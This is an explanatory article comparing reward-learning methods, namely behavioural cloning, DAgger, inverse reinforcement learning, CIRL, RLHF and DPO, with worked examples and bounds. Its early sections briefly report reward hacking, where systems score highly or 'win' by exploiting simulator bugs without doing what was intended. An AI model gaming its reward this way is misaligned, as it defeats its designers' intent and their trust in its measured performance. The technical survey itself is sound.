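# Implicit and explicit reward modelling: imitation learning, inverse reinforcement learning, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning and RLHF compared

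## What the methods have in common, and what "implicit" and "explicit" mean

Reward modelling is the part of machine learning that deals with specifying what a machine should achieve. A system that learns by trial and error needs a signal that separates good outcomes from bad ones, and engineers have several ways to supply that signal or do without it. In imitation learning, the machine copies what a person does. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), it infers a goal that would explain a person's behaviour. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) treats person and machine as partners in a game where only the person knows the goal. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which is used to train chatbots such as ChatGPT, developers fit a scoring function to people's judgements and then train the machine to score well on it. Sometimes an engineer can write the scoring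 function directly as a program.

Researchers often classify these methods as "implicit" or "explicit". These labels are of limited use because different research communities apply them to different things, and a method can easily be implicit in one sense and explicit in another.

### States, actions, rewards and returns

A person walks to the same place every morning by one of two routes. The pavement takes 3 minutes. The shortcut takes 2, one of them across grass. Over many mornings, the person takes the pavement 90% of the time. A machine has to learn from this person how to make the same trip well.

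The usual description of such a problem is a Markov decision process, for which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives the standard definitions:

- A *state* is everything about the present situation that bears on what happens next. Here it is where the walker stands.
- An *action* is something the walker can do in a state, such as turning onto the grass. A transition function gives the probability of each next state, and "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action, however the walker got there.
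- A *policy*, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. At the fork this walker's policy is 0.9 for the pavement and 0.1 for the shortcut.
- A *reward function* R gives a number for taking an action in a state.
- A *trajectory* is one complete run of states and actions, and its *return* is the sum of the rewards along it.

In symbols, the return of a trajectory τ with H steps is

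$$R(\tau) = \sum_{h=0}^{H-1} \gamma^h R(s_h, a_h),$$

where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Reinforcement learning is the search for a policy whose expected return is as high as possible.

Suppose only time and grass matter on the walk. The reward is −w_t for every minute of walking, plus a further −w_g for every minute on grass. The walk is so short that γ can be 1. The pavement then has a return of −3w_t and the shortcut a return of −2w_t − w_g. A person in a hurry has a large w_t, and a person in good shoes has a large w_g. The machine observes the walks but not the weights, and the methods differ in what it should conclude about the weights from the 90%.

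The same terms apply to language models. The state is the prompt and the text generated so far, and the action is the next word or word fragment. Many papers simplify this by treating a whole response as a single action with a single reward.

### Why people seldom just write the goal down

A two-weight reward for a walk is easy to write but almost certainly wrong, because it omits rain, the neighbour's flowerbed, and the colleague on the pavement at ten to nine. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) makes the general point that games come with a score, but tasks such as answering emails or running a business do not, and for those tasks the user has only an implicit understanding of the objective. People can recognise a good answer to an email, but few could give a formula for one.

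When engineers write a formula anyway, they tend to use something measurable that usually goes along with the goal. Leike and colleagues give the example of BLEU, a standard score for machine translation, which they call a poor proxy for real performance. Optimising such scores directly produces degenerate output. Hand-written formulas work better for simple physical tasks. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe a simulated walking robot whose reward researchers assembled by hand from bonuses for staying upright and moving forward and a penalty for effort. They warn that even there a careless formula can lead to reward hacking, where the machine scores highly without doing what anyone wanted.

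However, some surprises are welcome. In a 2016 match against a human Go champion, AlphaGo's 37th move was one that no human would have recommended, and it turned the game. Other programs have "won" by exploiting a bug in their simulator. A rule against everything unexpected would exclude both kinds of behaviour, so the reward has to reflect enough of the user's intention to tell them apart. Leike and colleagues propose learning *what* to achieve from the user, as a reward function, and leaving *how* to achieve it to reinforcement learning. Their proposal rests on two stated assumptions, that a machine can learn intentions accurately enough and that for many tasks judging an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. The second assumption is a good part of the case for asking people to judge instead of demonstrate, though it has exceptions. For example, judging a bare yes-or-no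 answer is about as hard as giving one.

### People as noisy choosers

To learn a goal from a person, a machine needs some assumption about how the goal produces what the person does. This assumption is the human model. The simplest one says that people always do the best thing available. It breaks at once on the walker, who takes the pavement on most mornings and the shortcut on others, with the same shoes and the same job. Most of the literature uses a softer assumption, the Boltzmann choice rule:

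$$P(\text{option}) = \frac{\exp(\text{reward of option}/T)}{\sum_{\text{all options}} \exp(\text{reward}/T)}$$

The temperature T sets how noisy the person's choices are. Suppose two options differ in reward by 1. The person picks the better one 73% of the time at T = 1, 98% at T = 1/4, and 56% at T = 4, which is close to chance. As T falls towards zero, the person becomes a perfect chooser, and each choice implies that the chosen option had at least as much reward as every other. Adding the same amount to every option's reward cancels from the numerator and denominator, so only differences in reward, relative to T, affect the choice probabilities.

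Many papers write β for 1/T and call it the rationality parameter. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes this Boltzmann-rational model as the most common way to model human feedback in reward learning. With two options, it reduces to the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which RLHF uses for comparisons. With whole trajectories as the options, it is the model used in maximum-entropy IRL, the version of IRL that Yu and colleagues describe. So two methods that look very different often share the same model of how people choose.

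*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) justifies the Boltzmann rule by considering a person whose choices fall short of the best by some fixed amount on average. Of all the probability distributions that fit this description, the Boltzmann rule has the maximum entropy, meaning that it assumes nothing further about the person. This is a respectable argument for using the rule as a default, but it isn't evidence that people behave this way, and there is plenty of evidence that they don't. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) notes that people depart from the optimum in systematic ways, and lists other researchers' attempts to account for this by modelling people who teach, avoid risk, discount the future inconsistently or treat near-identical options as one. Because the Boltzmann rule assumes that mistakes are random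 and serious mistakes are rare, a learner that uses it can't distinguish a preference from a habit that the person would disown on reflection.

### What "implicit" can refer to

In one use, "implicit" describes the evidence. The person never states, judges or writes down the goal, and the machine infers it from behaviour. For example, *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains a reward model on what chatbot users do anyway, such as clicking, copying a response or skipping it. The paper contrasts this with explicit feedback, meaning ratings and comparisons, for which users must stop and answer a question. Implicit feedback is easier to collect but harder to interpret. Users copy a response only if they like it and have some reason to copy it, so a response that nobody copied may be bad, or may be a good reply in a chat where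 nobody copies anything. Wang and colleagues therefore estimate the liking and the tendency to copy separately. They tested the method by simulating copying from datasets of explicit labels, so their results show that it can correct for a bias they introduced themselves, but not whether real users' copying follows the same pattern.

Authors disagree on whether demonstrations are implicit or explicit feedback. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats deliberate feedback, such as pressing a button, as explicit, and gestures and physiological signals as implicit. It classes demonstrations separately, as "instructive" feedback. *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems* (2025) also counts demonstrations as guidance and keeps "implicit" for what an agent infers from a user's actions. These categories are sensible for designing an interface.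 For learning a reward, it is more useful to ask whether the evidence ranks outcomes or merely results from the person's ranking of them. By that test, demonstrations are implicit, like a user's clicks. A driving instructor who shows a pupil how to park is acting deliberately but hasn't said what makes the parking good. Researchers are using this distinction when they contrast implicit reward modelling by IRL with explicit reward modelling by RLHF.

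A different literature uses "implicit" for the form of the result. Here the question is whether training leaves behind a separate reward function or a policy from which one can read a reward. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, define the two precisely. An explicit reward model takes a language model's internal representation of a prompt and response and passes it through one extra linear layer, which outputs a score. An implicit reward model has no extra layer. Its score for response y to prompt x is

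$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

where π is the language model, π_ref is a reference model (normally the same model before this training), and β is a fixed positive constant, unrelated to the rationality parameter that shares its letter. A response scores well if training has made it more probable than it used to be. The formula comes from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, which introduced DPO, a method for training a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Zhong, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models*, use "implicit" in the same way, next to reward models that output a number and reward models that write out a verdict. "Policy-encoded reward" is a clearer name, because nothing about the human evidence is implicit here. Razin and colleagues train both kinds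 of model on the same comparisons with the same loss.

The imitation literature uses the two words differently. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) calls imitation explicit when the learner sees the expert's states and actions, and implicit when it sees only the states. A camera above the path would give the learner the walker's position each second, but not which muscles moved. The missing actions are easy to fill in for a walk, but they are most of the problem for a robot arm learning from a video of a human hand. This sense of the words has little to do with goals. In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning through Implicit Imitation* (Price and Boutilier, 2011), the learner already has its own reward function, which may differ from the mentor's. It watches the mentor to find out what its own actions can do and which parts of the environment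 are worth exploring further.

A method's evidence and the form of its result can each be implicit or explicit, independently of the other. IRL starts from implicit evidence (behaviour) and produces an explicit reward function. DPO starts from explicit evidence (comparisons) and produces a reward encoded in a policy. When copying a demonstrator, both are implicit, and in RLHF both are explicit. This distinction matters when interpreting results about "implicit rewards". Razin and colleagues find that policy-encoded reward models often generalise worse than separate ones. This is relevant to choosing between DPO and RLHF, but not to whether behaviour or judgement is the better evidence, because they used the same evidence throughout their experiments.

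### Where each method sits

| Method | Evidence about the goal | What training produces | Human model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning, including supervised fine-tuning (SFT) of language models | Implicit: demonstrations, with actions | A policy | None, except that the demonstrator is worth copying |
| Imitation from observation | Implicit: the states an expert passes through | A policy | As for behavioural cloning |
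| Inverse reinforcement learning | Implicit: demonstrations | A separate reward function, then a policy | The person acts optimally or nearly so, often by the Boltzmann rule over trajectories |
| Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning | Mostly implicit: what the person does during a shared task | A belief about the reward, and a policy that acts on that belief | The person knows the reward and plays their part in the game, which may include teaching |
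| RLHF | Explicit: comparisons or ratings | A separate reward model, then a policy | The Boltzmann rule over the outcomes on show |
| DPO | Explicit: comparisons | A policy that encodes a reward | The same as RLHF |
| Hand-written reward | Explicit: a formula | A policy, trained on the formula | The designer wrote what they meant |
| Verifiable reward | Explicit: a program, such as a unit test or an answer key | A policy, trained on the program's output | Passing the check amounts to doing the task |

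Real systems combine methods from different rows. The RLHF pipeline that Rafailov and colleagues describe begins with supervised fine-tuning, so a chatbot built this way learns from demonstrations before anyone compares its answers. Wang and colleagues' copying data would go in the RLHF row, but with the evidence listed as implicit.

The last column deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. Even a hand-written reward relies on a strong assumption about people, namely that the designer made no mistakes.

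### Every kind of feedback as a choice

Jeon and colleagues noticed that one formula covers most of this table. They argue that the machine can treat anything a person does as a choice, made by the Boltzmann rule, from a set of things the person could have done. They call this *reward-rational choice*. It requires a set of options and a "grounding", which translates each option into trajectories of the robot. The grounding is needed because the reward function can only score trajectories directly, and an option may be a sentence or a button press.

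For a comparison, both ingredients are obvious because the options are the two trajectories on the screen and each stands for itself. For a demonstration, the options are all the trajectories the person could have demonstrated. Jeon and colleagues' title uses "implicit" in yet another sense, to mean that nobody lists these options for the person.

The framework is more interesting where the options are less obvious. When a person switches a robot off, the alternative was to do nothing and let it carry on. The framework treats this as a choice between two trajectories, one in which the robot stops where it is for the rest of the time and one in which it completes what it was about to do. The robot therefore learns something about what people want, besides having to stop. Similarly, a reward function written by an engineer is treated as one of many the engineer might have written, chosen because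 it gave good behaviour in the situations the engineer had in mind. The learner should stay unsure about all other situations, whereas a literal-minded learner would take the function as the goal. The state of a room is also evidence. If the shortest route through the room crosses a carpet and the carpet is spotless, people have presumably been walking around it.

Every kind of feedback now has a probability under the same unknown reward, so a learner can combine different kinds by multiplying their probabilities, provided that the pieces of feedback are independent given the reward. The learner can also work out which kind to ask for next. In the small environments that Jeon and colleagues tested, demonstrations were the most informative at the start, but comparisons became more informative later, for fine-tuning.

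They say that the scheme will not fit every type of feedback. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) also raises a practical problem. When the formula is applied directly to demonstrations, its denominator is a sum over every possible trajectory, a set that is huge or infinite. Researchers avoid this by approximating the sum or by splitting the demonstration into steps. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) uses the second approach. Each step becomes a choice among the actions available at that moment, and the learner scores an action by the expected return after taking it.

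A deeper problem is that the learner can be wrong about which options the person had. Freedman and colleagues give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts in flashy packaging because they never noticed the cheaper, larger bag beside it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. Similarly, if a parked van blocks the walker's shortcut on some mornings, a learner that assumes the shortcut was open will count those mornings as evidence that the walker prefers to avoid grass.

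To see how much harm this does, Freedman and colleagues simulated people who picked their best route through small grid worlds with lava in them, while the robot assumed a different set of routes from the one the person really had. They tried five kinds of mismatch. The median loss was zero in all five, so a wrong option set commonly left the robot behaving no worse. But some cases were very bad. These came when the two sets only partly overlapped and the best route was one that the robot thought possible but the person did not have. In the extreme, the person's choice is the worst route in the robot's assumed set, and the robot infers something close to the opposite of the true reward. In one example, the simulated person considered only routes that end at the goal, as people naturally would, and so demonstrated a long one that touched lava. The robot assumed that the person had also considered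 and rejected a lava-free route that stopped short of the goal, so it inferred a badly wrong reward. These results come from toy worlds with simulated people, so they don't show how often such cases arise in practice, but they do show that a small and natural error about the options can seriously mislead the robot.

Comparisons largely avoid this problem because the person sees both options. However, each answer covers only two outcomes, whereas a demonstration shows how one trajectory compares with all the others, if the assumption about the options holds. Behavioural cloning needs no option set because it does not try to explain the person's choices.

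## Copying behaviour: imitation learning

The main attraction of copying is that it doesn't require an explanation of the person's behaviour. If a person does a task well, a machine that acts as they would in every situation does it equally well, whatever the person cares about. Nobody has to find out whether the walker minds getting wet shoes or stepping on the neighbour's flowerbed, because a faithful copy avoids both. There is also no reward function for the engineers to get wrong or for the machine to exploit. Leike and colleagues favour reward modelling, but they accept that an agent that imitates aligned human behaviour well enough should be aligned too.

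Most of the technical work on imitation concerns the words "well enough".

### Predicting the next action

Behavioural cloning turns imitation into ordinary supervised learning. Developers record N pairs of a state s and the action a that the demonstrator took there. They then choose the policy that gives the recorded actions the highest probability, which is the same as minimising the log loss:

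$$L(\pi) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln \pi(a_i \mid s_i)$$

For the walker at the fork, let p be the probability that the clone takes the pavement. The loss, −(0.9 ln p + 0.1 ln(1 − p)), is lowest at p = 0.9, so the clone takes the pavement on 90% of mornings, as the walker does. A clone that always took the pavement would have an infinite loss, because it would assign the shortcut a probability of zero.

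The clone copies how often the walker takes the shortcut, 10% of mornings, without regard to the cause. Perhaps the walker takes it when late. The clone can learn this pattern if the recorded state includes the time. Otherwise, it will take the shortcut on a random tenth of mornings.

Language models learn in the same way, with the text so far as the state. If x is the prompt and y_t is the t-th word after it, the loss for one text is

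$$L(\pi) = -\sum_{t} \ln \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

This is the cloning loss in different notation. In pretraining, a model learns to predict huge amounts of existing text, so the demonstrators are in effect everyone who wrote that text, competent or not. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same formula, but developers now supply the demonstrations, which are answers they would like the model to give.

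### ALVINN and the driver who never drifts

An early attempt at this was ALVINN, a small neural network that steered a converted Chevy van at Carnegie Mellon University in the late 1980s. In *ALVINN*, Pomerleau describes training the first version on 1,200 artificial pictures of roads rather than on a human driver's steering. Each picture was labelled with the steering that would bring the van to the middle of the road seven metres ahead. After half an hour of training, the network could drive the van along a 400-metre path through the woods on campus, at half a metre per second. Under these limited conditions it did about as well as the university's best conventional system, which had taken months of programming and tuning.

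A network trained on artificial road images with only gentle bends had trouble with sharp ones. In *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau therefore trained the network while a person drove, with the camera image as the state and the person's steering as the action. It learned in under five minutes. But a competent driver stays in the middle of the road, so the training data contained no examples of how to get back there. The network was bound to drift a little when it drove by itself, which put it in situations the data didn't cover.

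Pomerleau's solution was to shift each camera image sideways in software, seven times to the left and seven to the right in 25-centimetre steps, and adjust the steering label to match. A single moment of driving gave 15 examples, most of which showed the van off-centre and were labelled with the steering needed to correct it. He also kept a store of 200 varied images, because training on a long straight stretch could otherwise make the network worse at bends. Networks trained this way, one for each type of road, drove the van on a dirt road, a bicycle path and a two-lane highway at up to its top speed of 20 miles per hour.

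Pomerleau calculated the 14 extra labels himself. The driver never steered back from 1.75 metres off-centre, so strictly speaking these labels aren't imitation. Pomerleau could work out the right steering because the geometry of a van on a road is simple. No comparable formula exists for most tasks that people would want to teach a machine by demonstration, such as answering a distressed customer.

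The trick also does not help with events that are missing from the recording. *Progress in Neural Network-based Vision for Autonomous Robot Driving*, a later paper on ALVINN, points out that a four-minute training run includes few or no passing cars, and that the network could drive erratically when one appeared.

### How small errors compound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much damage this kind of drift can do. Suppose a task takes T steps and each step has a cost between 0 and 1. Let ε be the clone's average probability per step of choosing a different action from the expert's, measured in the states that the expert visits. The argument then goes as follows:

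1. Until its first mistake, the clone is in states that the expert might have reached, so ε describes it correctly. The probability of a first mistake somewhere in T steps is at most Tε.
2. After a mistake, the clone may be in a state that appears nowhere in the demonstrations. Its error rate there could be anything, and in the worst case it pays the full cost at every remaining step, up to T in total.
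3. Multiplying the two gives an expected extra cost of at most T²ε.

If J is the total expected cost of a policy and π* is the expert's policy, this is

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

With a 1% error rate, the extra cost over a 10-step task is at most 1 out of a possible 10. Over 100 steps, the limit is 100 out of a possible 100, so the guarantee is worthless.

The bound is attractive because it holds for *any* cost function in the stated range, which formalises the claim that a good copy serves the person whatever they care about. Its weakness is the T² factor.

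Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that some problems are this bad. They cite Kääriäinen's formula for the expected number of mistakes made by a program that predicts a sequence from its own previous output. For example, a program might have to carry a yes or a no forward from step to step, and flip it by accident 1% of the time. A flipped answer stays wrong until another accident flips it back. The program would average one mistake in 100 steps if it received the correct previous value at each step, but it averages about 29 when it runs on its own output.

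The T² figure is a worst case, and many tasks don't reach it. A walker who strays half a metre to the left on a pavement is still on the pavement, and the next step is as easy as before. How close a real task comes to the worst case depends on how quickly one can recover from an error.

### DAgger: labelling the learner's own mistakes

Since the trouble comes from states that the expert never visits, one remedy is to let the learner find those states and ask the expert what to do in them. Ross and colleagues call their version DAgger, for "dataset aggregation":

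1. The expert does the task, and the developers train a first policy on the recording.
2. The learner does the task with its current policy, mistakes included.
3. The expert says, for each state that the learner reached, what the right action would have been.
4. The developers add these labels to all the earlier data and train a new policy on the whole collection.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4, and keep whichever policy performs best in validation.

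To see why this helps, imagine that the learner acts for the first t steps and the expert then takes over. Moving the handover one step later makes a difference only if the learner errs at that step. Let u be the most that a single wrong action can cost if the expert handles everything afterwards. Moving the handover through all T steps then adds at most uTε, where ε is now the error rate in the states that the *learner* visits. DAgger's guarantee has this form, up to a constant:

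$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon_N + O(1)$$

Here ε_N is the error of the best single policy on the data from all N rounds, and N must be roughly proportional to uT. With 100 steps, an error rate of 1% and mistakes that can be corrected with at most 5 in added loss, the main term is 5, whereas the best guarantee for plain cloning is 100.

The improvement depends on u being small. If one wrong step sends the walker off a cliff, u is as large as T and the bound grows with T² again. ε_N also differs from the ε of plain cloning and may well be larger, because one policy now has to be right both in the states the expert visits and in the unusual states that earlier learners reached. The proof also requires a "no-regret" training method, whose average performance over the rounds approaches that of the best fixed policy in hindsight. Strongly convex losses provide this property, but training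 deep neural networks generally doesn't guarantee it.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in Super Tux Kart, a racing game, by training a simple linear controller to steer around a track floating in space, with a person as the expert. Plain cloning did not improve with more laps of demonstration, because the laps were nearly all alike and included no examples of recovering from mistakes. With an earlier method by two of the same researchers, which mixes policies from successive rounds, the kart still fell off about twice per lap after 20 rounds. With DAgger, it almost never fell off after 5 rounds, and never after 15.

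In Super Mario Bros., the cloned player often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped well before reaching one and so was never right next to it. DAgger's learners got stuck in the same places during the early rounds, received labels for those situations, and learned to get out. They covered about 3,000 of the roughly 4,250 units in each stage.

The expert in the Mario experiment was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state, so it could label any number of situations without human effort. A human expert has to say, lap after lap, how they would steer a kart while the learner drives it. Training a physical system such as a car also means letting a half-trained learner make mistakes on a real road. Adversarial imitation, which is closely related to inverse reinforcement learning, also lets the learner practise but does not need an expert available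 to label new situations.

### When a longer task is no harder

Both bounds treat the error rate ε as given. But a longer demonstration contains more examples to learn from, so ε may fall as T rises. Treating each complete demonstration as a single example accounts for this.

Suppose that the expert always does the same thing in the same state, and that the developers choose among M candidate policies, one of which is the expert's own. Consider a candidate that would depart from the expert somewhere along the way on a fraction q of runs. The probability that it agrees with all of n independent demonstrations is (1 − q)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−qn). Allowing for all M candidates, it follows that with probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate that fits all the demonstrations departs from the expert on a fraction of runs no greater than ln(M/δ)/n. If the total reward for a run lies between 0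 and R, one departure can lose at most R, so

$$\text{expected loss of return} \le R\,\frac{\ln(M/\delta)}{n}$$

The bound no longer depends on T. With a million candidates, a thousand demonstrations and δ = 5%, the clone loses at most 1.7% of R, whether the task takes ten steps or ten thousand.

The argument extends to neural networks, which give probabilities to actions, if error is measured by log loss. The probability that a clone follows a whole demonstration is the product of its probabilities for each action in it. One minus this product is at most the sum of −ln π(a|s) along the demonstration, which is the log loss of the whole run. So the expected loss of return is at most R times the average log loss per demonstration. A developer can estimate this average from held-out demonstrations, without letting the clone act.

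These results hold under conditions that are easy to overlook:

- The total reward at stake must not grow with the length of the task. One point for arriving satisfies this. If every step can earn a point, R equals T, and the loss grows in proportion to T (which is still much better than T²).
- The candidates must include the expert's policy, or something very close to it.
- One policy has to serve for all the steps. If each step needs its own rule, the number of candidates multiplies with every step, and T returns through ln M.
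- The expert must be consistent. The walker, who takes different routes from the same fork, is not. For a demonstrator like this, one has to compare the probabilities of whole trajectories, and the bound then shrinks only with the square root of the clone's excess log loss, so it usually takes more demonstrations to reach the same accuracy.

The second condition probably explains why extra laps did not improve the kart's driving. The cloned controller was a linear function of the colours in a 25 by 19 pixel picture, and probably no such function can reproduce a person's steering. Yet after 15 rounds of DAgger, the same kind of controller never fell off the track. A linear controller could therefore drive well without steering like the person, but cloning, which only tries to imitate the person, had no way to find it. DAgger's advantage should be smaller where the learner is flexible enough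 to match its teacher.

Modern language models are among the most flexible learners, but they face the same mismatch between training and use, which language-modelling researchers call exposure bias. In training they continue text written by people, while in use they continue text that they mostly wrote themselves. If a model gives a wrong date in the second sentence of an answer, it has to continue from that error in the third, and its training text may contain few good examples of writers noticing and correcting their own mistakes partway through an answer.

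Ross and colleagues tested a small, related problem: reading handwritten words letter by letter, with the previous letter as a clue. A classifier that ignored the previous letter got 82% of letters right. One trained with the correct previous letter got 83.6%, and DAgger, which trained on the program's own guesses, got 85.5%. The mismatch therefore lowered accuracy by about two points, a much smaller effect than the 29-fold increase in Kääriäinen's example. They attribute this to the small share of the input that depends on earlier guesses, since most of it is the picture of the current letter. In a long chatbot answer, that share is large. However, the chatbot can also reread what it has written, and it can correct mistakes if it has learned from text that contains corrections.

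### What a copy needs from its source

The mathematics above assumes a demonstrator worth copying, and four caveats from Leike and colleagues concern what it takes to have one.

Demonstrations have to come from people who can do the task, although people who can't may still be able to judge how well it was done. Expert time is expensive, and Leike and colleagues leave open whether imitation needs more or less data than reward modelling. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe a case where these concerns hardly matter because the expert is an algorithm that works but is slow or needs a lot of memory. A network that has learned to imitate the algorithm can replace it in real-time use. Another advantage they give is that imitation learns from a direct supervised signal and usually trains much faster than reinforcement learning, which may need millions of steps of trial and error. Imitation is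 an excellent tool for such purposes, but it relies on the hard part, finding good behaviour to copy, already being done.

Leike and colleagues also doubt that actions reveal enough of the thinking behind them. A mathematician may solve a problem by noticing an analogy with another field, and that analogy may not appear in the finished proof. They discuss a scheme for recording more of the thinking, in which experts break a question into smaller ones and the machine imitates each step. To estimate how many pineapples there are in Denmark, an expert would ask for the population, the number of pineapples a Dane eats in a year and how long pineapples are kept. Cloning can then learn some of the reasoning that would otherwise be hidden, but not the steps that experts take without being aware of them. The benefits would also have to justify the large amount of writing required from experts.

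Their third caveat is that a useful agent has to keep behaving well in new situations, and a learned reward function may carry over to them more easily than learned behaviour. ALVINN's learned behaviour carried over only in part. It drove on stretches of road and in weather it had never met in training, but it could not handle sharp bends or passing cars. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis are fairly optimistic. They claim that an imitator that has learned the pattern in an expert's decisions can handle unseen cases with the same structure, including much larger problems than the original algorithm could manage. That claim depends heavily on what counts as the same structure. For ALVINN, a new stretch of the same road qualified but a road with another car on it did not, though a person would hardly notice the difference.

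Finally, a perfect imitator can only be as good as its source. Leike and colleagues allow that a machine can gain something by acting faster and by smoothing out human inconsistencies. The walker shows why smoothing is risky. A clone that always takes the most common route would use the pavement every morning. If the shortcut mornings were lapses, it is now better than the walker. If they were the mornings when the walker was late, it is worse, and the recording may not contain anything that would settle which they were. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis agree that matching the expert is the normal aim. They mention methods that reduce the influence of demonstrations thought to be poor, but to apply one, somebody has to supply a standard of good and bad that the demonstrations do not contain. (Whether a learned reward lets a machine surpass its demonstrator is a question for a later section.)

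Because of these caveats, Leike and colleagues conclude that imitation is unlikely to be competitive in the long run, though imitators might serve as research assistants for other alignment work. This conclusion is stronger for tasks that no human does well than for the many tasks where matching a competent person would be enough.

Suppose the council opens a footbridge, and the trip over it takes two and a half minutes with no grass. The walker's clone will still produce a probability for the bridge, but nothing in its data determines what that number should be. Someone who knew the reasons for the walker's habit could predict the walker's preference before anyone had crossed the bridge. Under the two-weight reward, a person prefers the pavement to the shortcut only if a minute on grass bothers them more than the extra minute of walking, and such a person should like the bridge better than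 either.

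## Inferring the reward behind behaviour: inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) estimates the walker's two weights from the recorded walks, then searches for the route with the highest return, even if the walker has never taken it.

*Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave the problem its standard form. Ng and Russell motivated it with an assumption behind all of reinforcement learning, that the reward function is a more compact, robust and transferable description of a task than the policy. A policy for getting around a town needs an instruction for every junction and every destination, while the same two reward weights cover the whole town. A new bridge would make many of the instructions out of date without changing the weights. Ng and Russell also saw a scientific use for the method, in finding out what reward an animal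 or other natural system is optimising.

However, this argument applies only when the inferred reward is correct. A wrongly inferred reward is just as compact, and its errors carry over to every new map.

### Rewards that make the behaviour optimal

In Ng and Russell's basic version, the learner knows the states, the actions, the transition probabilities and the expert's policy, which they take to be optimal. The unknown is the reward R(s) of each state. For simplicity, call the expert's action a₁ in every state. Let P₁ be the matrix of transition probabilities under a₁, and P_a the matrix under some other action a. The derivation, which Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, sets out for students, goes as follows:

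1. The value V of a state is its own reward plus the discounted value of whatever comes next. Under the expert's policy this means V = R + γP₁V, so V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R.
2. The policy is optimal if no other action would do better in any state, so R + γP₁V must be at least as large as R + γP_aV.
3. R appears on both sides and cancels.

What remains is a condition on the reward alone, which must hold in every state and for every other action a:

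$$(P_1 - P_a)(I - \gamma P_1)^{-1} R \ge 0$$

Any reward that satisfies these inequalities explains the behaviour perfectly. Many always do, including a reward of zero everywhere, under which all behaviour is optimal. (Why so many rewards fit, and what would narrow them down, is the subject of a later section.) Ng and Russell therefore add a criterion for choosing among them. They prefer the reward under which the expert's action beats the next-best action by the widest margin, less a penalty for large rewards:

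$$\max_R \; \sum_s \min_{a \ne a_1} \big[Q(s,a_1) - Q(s,a)\big] - \lambda \sum_s |R(s)|$$

Here Q(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the expert afterwards, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Each |R(s)| has an upper limit, since otherwise scaling up the reward could widen the margin indefinitely. The problem is a linear program, which computers solve efficiently.

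For a walker who *always* takes the pavement, the pavement beats the shortcut by w_g − w_t. If each weight lies between 0 and 1, this margin is widest at w_g = 1 and w_t = 0. These weights describe somebody who would walk for an hour to avoid a minute on grass, and who wouldn't care whether to take the bridge or the pavement. The criterion favours rewards that make the demonstrator's choice look obvious, but real choices are often close, so it should be treated as a heuristic, which is how Ng and Russell presented it.

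The original walker, who takes the pavement on 90% of mornings, doesn't fit this version. A perfect optimiser uses both routes only if they are exactly tied, and then we can infer no more about the reward from a 90–10 split than from a 50–50 split.

### Feature matching

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoided the choice among rewards by requiring only that the machine perform as well as the expert. This is easier because the machine may not need to know which reward is the right one.

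They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, R(s) = w·φ(s). On the walk, the features are minutes of walking and minutes on grass. Let μ(π) be the total of each feature that policy π collects on average, with discounting. The expected return of π is then w·μ(π). So if the learner's totals are within ε of the expert's, and the weight vector has length at most 1,

$$|w \cdot \mu(\pi) - w \cdot \mu(\pi_E)| \le \|w\|\,\|\mu(\pi) - \mu(\pi_E)\| \le \varepsilon$$

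This holds for every such w, including the true one, which nobody knows. To find a policy with matching totals, the algorithm repeats a short loop:

1. Estimate the expert's feature totals from the demonstrations, and start with any policy.
2. Find the weights under which the expert outscores every policy found so far by the largest margin.
3. If that margin is at most ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, add it to the list and return to step 2.

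The output is a mixture of the policies on the list, weighted so that its totals are close to the expert's. Abbeel and Ng prove that the loop ends after a small number of rounds and that the resulting policy performs nearly as well as the expert under the expert's unknown reward.

The walker averages 2.9 minutes of walking and 0.1 minutes on grass. Suppose the algorithm starts with a policy that always takes the shortcut, with 2 minutes of walking and 1 minute on grass. The weights that best separate the walker from this policy penalise grass and reward time spent walking. The best policy for those weights always takes the pavement, with 3 minutes of walking and none on grass. No weights give the walker a higher reward than both policies, so the algorithm stops. A mixture of 90% pavement and 10% shortcut matches the walker's averages exactly. The machine now behaves just like the walker,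 even though the reward it learned favours longer walks.

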